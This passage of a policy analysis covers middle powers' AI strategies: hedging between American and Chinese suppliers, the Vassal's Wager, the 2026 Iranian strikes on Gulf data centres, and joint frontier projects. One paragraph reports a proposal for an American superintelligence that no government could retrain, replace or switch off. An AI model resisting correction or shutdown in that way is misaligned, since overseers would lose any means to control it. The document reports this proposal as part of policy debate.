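Tim Fist, who studies AI infrastructure, told the AI news publication Transformer in late 2024 that such conditions might grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" system shared by many countries. The phrase echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test used American heavy water.

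In the Gulf, however, the United States has accepted mainly a computing industry. Neither country had a frontier project that the United States had tried and failed to stop, and American companies will run much of the new capacity. The Emirati industry may even be absorbed into the American one, since the country's flagship AI firm plans to become American. France in the 1970s had its own working nuclear arsenal and bargained from a much stronger position.

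The agreements probably reduce the Emirates' desire to enter frontier AI more than their ability to do so. Renting out data centres satisfies the commercial motive, and a frontier project that annoyed Washington would put the next shipment of chips at risk. But the terms do not appear to forbid such a project, and a shortage of experienced engineers limits the Emirates more than any promise they have made.

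Saudi Arabia is more constrained, because the United States can still refuse it a licence. If a Saudi or Emirati laboratory started training a model near the frontier, American officials would have to decide whether to add a limit on training and what to offer in return.

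## Choosing between American and Chinese technology

If Washington refused a Saudi laboratory the chips for a frontier training run, the laboratory could ask a Chinese company instead. It would get fewer and weaker chips, if it got any, but Saudi officials could mention the possibility in their talks with the Americans. They would be hedging, which means keeping working ties with two rival suppliers or patrons to avoid depending wholly on either.

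A country that aligns with the United States or China commits itself to one supplier in return for better terms. A politically neutral government may still buy all its chips from one side. A state that builds its own frontier model wants to avoid relying on either country's models, though it would probably train its own on American chips.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "hedging" more loosely, for any country that combines several foreign suppliers with some domestic technology. One of its examples is Japan, which gets its chips and much of its cloud computing from American companies but develops its own Japanese-language models. This protects Japan if one company raises its prices, but it would help much less if the US government cut Japan off.

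### Mixing suppliers layer by layer

A country's technology stack is the chips, cloud services, models and software that its AI runs on. These layers can come from different countries. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur could use a Malaysian application built on an Alibaba model, running on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre. The switching times in the table are rough judgements.

| Layer | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers | What American conditions forbid or discourage | Time to switch |
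|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei | Using Huawei's AI chips, or passing American chips to China | Years |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence | Months |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | Little in general, though a contract may add limits | Days to months |
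| Applications | Many | Many | Little outside defence and telecoms | Varies |

American conditions are strictest for chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules, because they were probably made with American technology and without a licence. But the export rules do not stop a foreign company from downloading a Chinese model and running it on Nvidia chips. A government that depends on the United States for hardware can therefore still use both American and Chinese models fairly freely.

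Washington also wants its partners to choose a side politically. Pax Silica, its non-binding initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings. In July China launched a rival World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. It has cheap electricity and minerals used in AI hardware, and Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) reports that the country has attracted record Chinese investment and a data centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia.

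The State Department drafted a letter telling 35 governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but it made much the same point publicly in October. Brookings notes that in the draft the department never mentions China and objects to "duplicative initiatives" in general, which could include projects that middle powers run among themselves.

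### What each side can supply

China's best offer is its open-weight models, which are free to download and some months behind the best American ones. A government that has copied the weights to its own servers can keep using them whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, prompted by the arrival of Kimi K3 in 2026, examines what such models mean for American companies.

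A country that relies on Chinese open models may not get the next version, however. In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, but might apply only to future models and might never take effect. If they did, the country could keep using the open models it already had, which would protect it well against a sudden cut-off, but it would fall further behind the longer the limits lasted.

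Chinese hardware is a much weaker alternative because Huawei makes so few chips. The company could probably equip a foreign ministry or a showcase project, but a government that needed tens of thousands of chips for a frontier training run would be competing with Huawei's Chinese customers. A country that lost access to American chips could still run Chinese models on the chips it already had, but it would struggle to add more.

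The United States sells better technology than China but attaches more conditions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) complained that the United States had courted a few rich autocracies, such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and neglected larger countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. It warned that without a real American offer, the larger countries might ignore complaints about their ties to China. Brazil and Indonesia have since joined the countries that need licences for American AI chips, which makes the American offer less attractive to them.

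### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia

The United Arab Emirates used to hedge between American and Chinese technology but largely stopped. American officials worried that G42, the country's main AI company, would pass technology to China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese shares, including a stake in ByteDance. These steps cost it money before any large delivery of American chips, so they were stronger evidence of its commitment to Washington than a promise would have been.

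In May 2026, two months after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a conference in Washington that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it", referring to American technology. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) takes this as a sign that the war had not changed the UAE's plans. An ambassador in Washington would be expected to say this, but G42's break with its Chinese suppliers makes the statement easier to believe.

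Countries have less need to choose a side for models than for chips. In 2025, well after G42's break with China, researchers in Abu Dhabi worked with the company to build K2 Think on Alibaba's open Qwen model. Aligning with the United States has also had mixed results for the Emirates. They got American chips without needing a licence in July 2026, but a month earlier their users had lost access to Anthropic's best models, along with everyone else.

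Saudi Arabia has kept more ties with China. Huawei and Alibaba both sell cloud services there. In 2024 a venture fund belonging to Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, and in 2025 Aramco said it was running a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. But Humain, the main Saudi AI company, has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The Saudi government seems to be hedging through some companies while keeping Humain acceptable to Washington. These ties may be part of the reason Saudi buyers still need licences while Emirati buyers mostly don't, though the Emirates' help in the war against Iran probably mattered more.

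India has little chance of using China as a second patron. It banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps after the border clash of 2020, and it joined Pax Silica in 2026. But in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, which would let it use Chinese models without trusting a Chinese company to run them. India can hedge against Washington with these models and its own, but a threat to move closer to Beijing would not be credible.

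Malaysia shows how little room some countries have to hedge between the two powers. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, but the government backed away from the plan almost immediately. In July it began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Washington still added Malaysia to its licence list in November 2026. The new American rule on large Chinese customers also threatens part of Malaysia's data centre business, because ByteDance and other Chinese companies rent computing power there.

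Neighbouring Singapore signed Pax Silica in 2025, around the time its national AI programme switched the base of its regional language model from a Meta model to Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore now needs licences too. Hass (2025) argues in *US-China AI Competition* that Southeast Asian countries should still balance between the two powers, because being seen as aligned exclusively with one against the other would be dangerous.

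### What hedging does to a threat

Suppose access to American chips and models is worth 100 units to Malaysia, and Chinese replacements would be worth 60 after subtracting the losses from switching. If America threatens to cut it off, Malaysia stands to lose 40 units, rather than the 100 it would lose with no Chinese option. It should therefore refuse any demand that would do it more than 40 units of harm. Chan, quoted in Fortune, makes a similar point that "swing countries" gain power because Beijing needs partners for its coalition.

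The advantage shrinks if Malaysia waits until Washington has cut it off. China would then know that Malaysia had no other supplier, and could demand almost all of the 60 units in return for help. A hedge is worth most if the country signs the contract or downloads the model before the cutoff, because the second supplier can't raise the price afterwards.

Hedging can also reduce what the first supplier is willing to sell. Suppose Washington gains 20 units by supplying a country and loses 200 if the technology leaks to China. It should sell only if the chance of a leak is below 10 per cent. If that chance is 4 per cent with American equipment alone but 15 per cent with Huawei engineers in the building, bringing in Huawei would lose the country its American supplier. Using separate sites and staff for each supplier would reduce the risk of a leak. Chatham House warns that a country buying from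 American, Chinese and European suppliers may attract suspicion from all of them, especially if the technology is for defence.

Hedging weakens threats to withhold technology, but it would not help South Korea resist a threat to its military protection, because a Chinese offer does nothing to replace American troops. Moving towards China might even make a frontier project less safe by giving Washington more reason to sabotage it. Washington could tolerate a model under South Korean control, but would be much more alarmed if Chinese engineers had access to it. On the other hand, an American attack on a project with Chinese staff would risk a crisis with Beijing, which may make Washington hesitate.

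### The Vassal's Wager

Full alignment avoids most of this suspicion. An aligned country gets better technology sooner and has fewer systems to integrate. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for a state that faces acute security threats or has few engineers. But such a country has few options if its patron's priorities change.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes a much larger danger. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI and that AI comes to do most of the important work in AI research. The argument then runs as follows:

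1. The best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage grows.
2. The superpowers race to build superintelligence, because the winner could overwhelm everyone else.
3. One superpower wins and dominates the world, or humans lose control of the AI, or a trailing superpower attacks the leader and starts a major war.
4. A middle power can neither win this race nor stop it, so it may back one superpower and hope.

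The paper is pessimistic about this last strategy, which it calls the Vassal's Wager, because it succeeds only if several conditions are all met. The patron must win, keep control of its AI, avoid a war, and afterwards respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally could not force it to do. If, to use invented figures, these had chances of 70, 80, 80 and 70 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions were met, the strategy would succeed about 31 per cent of the time.

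Neutrality isn't necessarily safer. A neutral country would also suffer from a loss of control, and perhaps from a war between the superpowers. Suppose that a victorious superpower respects the sovereignty of its own allies 70 per cent of the time, of neutral countries 50 per cent and of its rival's allies 20 per cent. With the same chances of avoiding an accident and a war, the aligned country keeps its sovereignty about 35 per cent of the time and the neutral one 32 per cent. Most of the danger comes from the race. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up by the same research group, therefore proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, rather than advising them to choose a better patron.

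Nuclear weapons do not solve the problem, according to "Modeling the geopolitics of AI development", because any nuclear red line against AI development would be "both hazy and terminal". It would be hazy because AI improves gradually, with no single event like a test explosion to forbid. It would be terminal because nuclear threats, unlike sanctions, can't escalate in small steps. Hardly anyone would believe a French threat to strike American data centres over a training run, since carrying it out could destroy France.

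This argument is convincing about whether a middle power could stop a superpower's AI project, but less convincing about whether it could survive one. France could keep its independence without preventing American superintelligence, provided it could still inflict enough damage to deter an attack. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) argues that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 290 warheads, about the size of France's, would leave 14 or 15. Delaney also lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons why superintelligence might not bring a decisive advantage. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy concedes in the interview that having them does not rule out coercion.

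Other outcomes are possible. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes one in which no state gains a decisive advantage and governments keep bargaining until they reach a treaty that AI systems enforce. A superpower might also pause out of self-interest, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

The Vassal's Wager may also understate the leverage that some middle powers have through the supply chain. "Modeling the geopolitics of AI development" accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding equipment, but predicts that the superpowers would replace them as suppliers within "a handful of years". If superintelligence is only a few years away, as the fast scenario supposes, replacing them would take long enough for their leverage to matter, unless advanced AI speeds up the process.

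Even if AI progress stalls before machines can automate research, middle powers will lose bargaining power as American and Chinese companies automate their economies, according to the paper. But hedging would be more useful in that world than in the race, because second-best models could still handle most tasks.

### Whether to seek access instead of building

Policy researchers disagree about how much independence is worth pursuing. Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers keep control of the layers that matter most and accept dependence elsewhere. Under this approach, a country would use a cheap Chinese open model where this is secure, rather than duplicate one for symbolic reasons. However, Brookings expects regulators to reject Chinese controllers in hospitals and power grids. It also expects Washington to resist the approach, perhaps by attaching conditions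 to chip licences or using security ties to discourage countries from taking part. Modular sovereignty is a sensible way to limit the damage if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but Brookings admits that Japan's flagship project would still run on Nvidia chips.

Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie argue that the choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect Washington to restrict access more aggressively, and a Chinese substitute would then be worth much less. They think controlling an essential part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. South Korea and the Netherlands have such control, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

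Chatham House has published differing advice. Its February paper presents alignment as the most coherent strategy for many middle powers, but recommends hedging for countries such as Singapore and Japan that have the expertise and face no immediate existential threat. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) favors coordination among middle powers and warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It appeared on 3 June, nine days before the American order cut off foreign users.

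Tom Davidson of Forethought advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because they would find it very hard to catch up. He says they should instead insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To get this, they could host secure data centres, invest in the leading AI companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson thinks access might be enough because AI needs factories, workers and local knowledge to create wealth, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to their customers.

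If Washington refuses, Davidson wants middle powers to be willing to turn to China, and ultimately to threaten to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. But the threat would be believable only if they already had a working relationship with Beijing, which Washington increasingly treats as disloyalty. South Korea would also be threatening the country that defends it. And if Beijing does restrict its own best models, turning to China might still not get middle powers what they wanted.

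As a fallback, Davidson suggests pressing for American superintelligence that refuses to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. This would remove the need to trust future presidents, but only if no American government could retrain, replace or switch off the system. Davidson admits that such a permanent transfer of power to AI might seem insane to Americans.

Countries that followed this plan would not build frontier models, so neither superpower would need to deter them from doing so. Washington would instead need to deter them from supplying China. South Korean memory or Dutch lithography machines could help China far more than a South Korean model would.

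## Regional rivalries beneath the great-power contest

A country can have a hostile neighbour even if it leaves frontier models to American companies and gives neither superpower a reason to threaten it. The United Arab Emirates had sided with Washington on AI, but Iranian drones hit data centres on its territory in March 2026. An understanding about AI between Washington and Beijing would not have prevented the strikes.

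A nested rivalry is a contest between neighbours inside a larger contest between great powers. Neighbours compare their AI with each other's and may care little how far either is from the frontier. Suppose India's best model is two years behind the American leader and Pakistan's is five years behind. Pakistani officials would see an old enemy three years ahead of them, even though American officials would consider India too far behind to threaten the United States.

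### Stability at the top and fighting below

The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars more likely. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk a border clash with less fear of escalation. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

Snyder described a single pair of states that might fight at different levels of violence. Applying his idea to regional rivals requires a further argument, because a stable balance between the United States and China does not protect Pakistan from Indian retaliation. That balance might make regional wars more likely if each superpower stayed out for fear of clashing with the other. But the same fear can lead superpowers to restrain their partners, as Washington and Moscow did when they pushed for a ceasefire in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

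India and Pakistan are the usual test of the original paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out without sending its forces across the line, in a war that killed roughly a thousand soldiers. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, Indian aircraft bombed a site well inside Pakistan. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets across Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones.

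This record fits the paradox fairly well. The fighting has continued and has reached deeper into Pakistan, but none of it has come close to the 1971 war, when neither side had nuclear weapons and India's invasion split Pakistan in two. However, the insurgency in Kashmir began in 1989, so some of this violence would probably have happened without nuclear weapons.

Paul Kapur, another political scientist, argued in 2005 that the paradox gets South Asia backwards. The paradox depends on nuclear war being very unlikely, but Pakistan benefited from the fear that a small war might turn nuclear. That fear discouraged India from invading and quickly brought American diplomats to the region.

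Applied to AI, Snyder's logic implies that neighbours will sabotage each other's laboratories when they are confident that the conflict will stay small. Kapur's implies that a weak state may attack a data centre because the conflict might grow and force a great power to step in. Iran's behaviour in 2026 was closer to what Kapur described.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states with missiles and drones, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates. In Bahrain, a nearby strike also damaged an AWS site.

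The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Amazon divides each cloud region into isolated "availability zones" to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the area had outages, but *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the disruption as local and limited compared with the worldwide failures that AWS software faults have caused.

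Some of the damage lasted much longer. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still offline. Most customers had by then used backups or copies to move elsewhere, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

After the first attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Intel, Apple and Meta. Days later, the Iranian military threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, in a video that showed a map of the site.

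Both sides attacked computing infrastructure. News reports described a strike on a data centre in Tehran. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also mentions physical and cyber attacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's digital infrastructure, but does not name the sites.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but it collapsed within days. In July the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Amazon's public status page could not confirm or refute the claim, because the region had already been offline for months.

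### Which sites Iran meant to hit

Accounts of the first attacks differ about Bahrain. Amazon reported that drones "directly struck" its two Emirati sites but only landed near the Bahraini one. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites a statement from Iran's Fars News Agency that the Bahraini site was a deliberate target.

Both accounts could be true, since Amazon was describing where the drone landed and Fars was describing where Iran had aimed it. Iran may have tried to hit the data centre and missed. Or it may have hit something else nearby and claimed the damage as a success because that suited its message.

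The evidence of intent is stronger for the strikes in the Emirates. RUSI considers deliberate targeting there highly likely, since Iranian strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. Two direct hits on separate buildings of the same company in one morning would also be an unlikely coincidence.

### Why Iran did it

Fars said Iran attacked the Bahraini site to identify its role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use AWS, and Kahn reports that they ran Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence tasks. But RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether these particular buildings were used for any military work, so it could not have counted on weakening American forces by hitting them.

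Economic pressure is a better explanation. On the tenth day of the war, Kamal Kharazi, an adviser to the supreme leader's office, told CNN that only economic pain would end it. Pleitgen and Otto report in *Iran is ready for a long war with the US* that Iran was willing to keep attacking Gulf countries so that they would persuade President Trump to step back. Damaging a data centre served this purpose because it hurt an American company and the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest.

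Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for treating investment in the data centers as a test of loyalty and then giving them military uses. This fits Iran's stated reason for attacking them, though Iran also hit many Gulf targets unrelated to computing.

None of these reasons has much to do with frontier AI. Iran was a regional power fighting an open war, and it attacked commercial cloud sites that mostly served banks, shops and government offices. It was not trying to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether a state would sabotage a rival's AI project in peacetime, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) supposes.

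The attacks showed that cheap drones can disable a large data centre, which supports MAIM's premise that such sites are hard to defend. American ownership did not protect the data centres, and probably made them more attractive targets for Iran.

Later in the year Iranian officials threatened to exploit the same weakness. Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that in October Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack such sites across the region if intense fighting resumed. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that in November Rezaei told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and added, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet."

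This is deterrence, but the logic differs from MAIM's. Under MAIM, a state threatens a data centre because it fears what the owner is building there. Iran wanted to prevent an attack on itself, so it threatened data centres that their owner valued. This kind of threat becomes more powerful as American companies build more data centres in the Gulf.

It has not worked especially well so far. Iran threatened the American companies and Stargate in April, but the United States still resumed its attacks in July. Rezaei's forecast also looks exaggerated. Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, lost most of its service in two Gulf countries without any sign of a national crisis. The forecast might become more realistic if several of the planned gigawatt sites were running and all failed at once.

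### Whether the attacks changed Gulf plans

Soliman argued in May that Iran had failed to frighten investors. Gulf governments still had enough money to invest for decades, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. In October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry also said the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

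Soliman also thinks the Gulf states can defend their data centres, and cites figures for the war up to 6 May:

| Weapon | Launched | Hit something | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | About 93% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | About 95% |

These are good results for air defences, but a data centre is a large target that cannot move. If 5 per cent of drones get through and each drone's chance is independent, an attacker who sends 20 at one campus has a 64 per cent chance of landing at least one. With 50 drones, the chance is 92 per cent. One small warhead will not destroy a campus, but Kahn quotes Winter-Levy as saying that losing some cooling units can be enough to shut a data centre down.

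The Emirati government seems to take the danger more seriously than its public statements suggest. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials will probably spread the planned five-gigawatt campus over several places. They are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Work on the first gigawatt was continuing with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the developer, G42, said the project was progressing as planned.

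Iran may have changed the design of the Gulf's data centres more than the ambition behind them. Scattered sites are fine for serving customers but less convenient for a single large training run, so they would make an Emirati frontier project somewhat harder to carry out, as well as harder to bomb.

American analysts worry instead that the United States could come to depend on these sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that bunkers, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. If training clusters that take years to replace end up concentrated abroad, Washington might also have to promise to defend them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written just before the war, predicted that computing would tie the United States to the Gulf much as oil had, even though official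 American strategy was to give the region less attention.

Soliman is probably right that the Gulf states will keep building. But an American company can put its most important training run in a safer country, and being close to users in the Gulf doesn't help with training. So the war is a stronger reason not to train frontier models in the Gulf than not to run finished ones there.

### India and Pakistan

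An Indian model well behind the frontier could alarm Pakistan years before it alarmed Washington. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army, and it keeps many of its missiles on trucks that it can move to avoid detection. If Indian AI became good at finding those trucks in satellite images, or at breaking into the networks that control the missiles, Pakistani generals might doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike.

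Beijing might be alarmed fairly early too, because India is its rival. Pakistan's best option is therefore to ask China for help. China already supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons, and Pakistan could run open Chinese models immediately. Pakistan could also hide its missiles better or put them on higher alert, though higher alert would increase the risk of an accidental launch.

Pakistan could hack an Indian laboratory or fire missiles at data centres around Mumbai. Hacking is much more likely because, after the fighting of 2025, both governments would expect a missile strike on Mumbai to bring a far larger reply.

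### Israel and Iran

Israel's lead in military AI already worries Iran but not the United States, Israel's ally. Iran cannot close the gap soon, but it has shown that it can hit research sites inside Israel. In June 2025, an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute. In 2026, Iran also attacked American companies in the Gulf, where the targets were closer.

A regional power might also attack a rival's AI project even if neither superpower felt threatened by it. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and might attack an Iranian AI project long before the project neared the frontier. A model that could guide drones or hack Israeli power stations might be reason enough. Washington might learn of the plan only shortly before the attack.

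### The two Koreas and Japan

North Korea has even more reason than Pakistan to fear its neighbour's AI. South Korean military plans include destroying North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent, and better AI would make the missiles easier to find. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. If a South Korean model made such an attack easier, or North Korean leaders merely thought it did, a false alarm could lead to a nuclear strike.

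North Korea's hackers are its most useful tool in this rivalry. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and they could plausibly try to steal a South Korean model's weights. North Korea has few advanced chips to run a large model, but it could still sell the weights or use them for hacking. It could also shell or bomb data centres near Seoul, but that would risk a war that would probably end the regime.

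Japan would see a South Korean lead differently. The two countries have bitter disputes over Japan's colonial rule, but both are American allies and neither is likely to sabotage the other. A Japanese government that felt left behind would more plausibly increase spending on its own model or ask to share South Korea's. The likely result is another entrant. Washington might notice only because its allies were duplicating each other's work.

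### When a great power owns the chips

In all three regions, a model could alarm the weaker state even if neither superpower thought it worth making threats over. That state's response could still involve the United States, because American companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity, including large sites abroad.

If a missile hit a site in Abu Dhabi where an American company was training its next model, American engineers might be among the dead. The company could resume training from a saved copy of the model, but only if it had enough spare chips elsewhere. If the delay let a Chinese developer take the lead, American officials would treat the attack as more than property damage and might suspect that Beijing had encouraged it. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, so a missile aimed at one could easily be mistaken for an attack on the other.

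The attacks of 2026 do not show how Washington would respond, because it was already at war with Iran. A state at peace with the United States has a strong reason to avoid hitting American property. Pakistan, for example, would probably hesitate to hit a Microsoft data centre in India, even if it were willing to hit an Indian-owned one nearby. American ownership may thus discourage an attacker that wants to keep Washington out of a conflict, but attract one that is already fighting Washington or hopes to make it intervene.

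A host government may welcome this protection, since American chips could partly serve the purpose that American troops serve in South Korea. But it might then take greater risks with its neighbours, and it would find it harder to stay neutral in an American war. In August 2026, DW reported, Rezaei declared that any country joining American economic restrictions on Iran would count as an enemy.

Attacks by armed groups would be even harder to respond to. The Houthis, Yemeni rebels supported by Iran, claimed two attacks on Riyadh's airport in October 2026, one of which killed 12 people. If they hit a data centre that an American company ran for Saudi Arabia's Humain, Washington would have to decide whether to retaliate against the Houthis, against Iran, or not at all.

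China could face a similar problem. Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a small but growing presence in the Gulf, according to RUSI, and Pakistan might turn to Chinese companies for computing power if it wanted to catch up with India. An Indian strike on a data center in Pakistan supplied by those companies could kill Chinese staff and draw Beijing into a war between two nuclear states. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents might then be useful, if both governments were willing to use it to discuss attacks by other countries.

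## Joint frontier projects as a substitute for national ones

In a pooled project, several states jointly fund and govern the development of frontier AI. Allies such as France and Canada might do this, but rivals such as India and Pakistan will not. Supporters hope that a share in one good model would satisfy governments that might otherwise each try to build their own. The United States and China would then have one new project to worry about instead of several.

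A great power could lead a joint frontier project and admit its allies, or middle powers could run one themselves. Instead of pooling chips, middle powers could also pool their influence by promising not to build superintelligence and pressing everyone else to stop trying to build it.

### The Multilateral Force

American officials tried something similar with nuclear weapons. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed a NATO missile force that the allies would own together. By 1963 the plan for this Multilateral Force was a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with a crew from at least three countries on each ship. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on a destroyer.

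The fleet was mainly meant to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but American officials doubted that it would permanently accept a lower status than Britain and France. Miller notes that even Kennedy, despite his fear of proliferation, was unwilling to give up the fleet.

The allies never settled who could fire the missiles. The American president was to keep a veto, so the other allies would help pay for missiles they could use only with American consent, the same condition that already applied to the American missiles protecting them. Some American officials hinted that the veto might lapse if Western Europe united politically. These hints made the fleet more attractive to West Germany but alarmed the Soviet Union, which did not want West Germans to have any control over nuclear weapons.

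President de Gaulle refused to take part and pressed West Germany to stay out too. Many members of Congress disliked the idea of sharing warheads. Britain's new Labour government proposed a looser arrangement in 1964, and that December President Johnson stopped pushing the allies to agree.

Two years later NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers, including West Germany's, discussed targets and when the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The ministers got information and a chance to object, but no new control over whether the weapons were fired. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

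Consultation was not the only influence on West Germany, which also had American troops on its soil and faced strong pressure to sign. But it cost far less than a fleet and seems to have been enough. The Multilateral Force had a problem whoever held the veto, because the allies would gain little if Washington kept it and other countries would see a new nuclear power if Washington gave it up.

The members of a joint AI project would have to decide who can switch the model off. If the United States could, its allies might lose a model they had paid for as suddenly as they lost Fable in June 2026. Allies could discuss any cut-off in advance in an AI version of the Nuclear Planning Group. Like the original, it would not give them a veto, but it would at least give them warning.

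### Projects that include the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. It would begin with a pilot project, add chips in stages, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. One model for it is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which an American contractor builds the F-35 aircraft with subcontractors from the participating countries.

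The F-35 programme shows that contributing to a joint project does not guarantee a country access to what it produces. Turkey helped fund the aircraft, made parts for it and planned to buy about 100. After Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 and withheld the jets. An ally in an American-led AI project might expect similar treatment if it bought Huawei chips.

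The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would also include the United States, but its members would not train a model together. Democracies would speed up approval of one another's data centres, cooperate on critical minerals, do joint research on AI safety and security, and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Companies would presumably still own most of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to shorten their permit queues and not to spend scarce public money subsidising a lucrative industry.

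Such a coalition could bring more computing power to Europe, and it would give American companies more to lose if Washington cut Europe off. But Washington could still withdraw any model France gained through it, so the coalition suits governments with commercial aims better than those that fear dependence.

### A project without the United States

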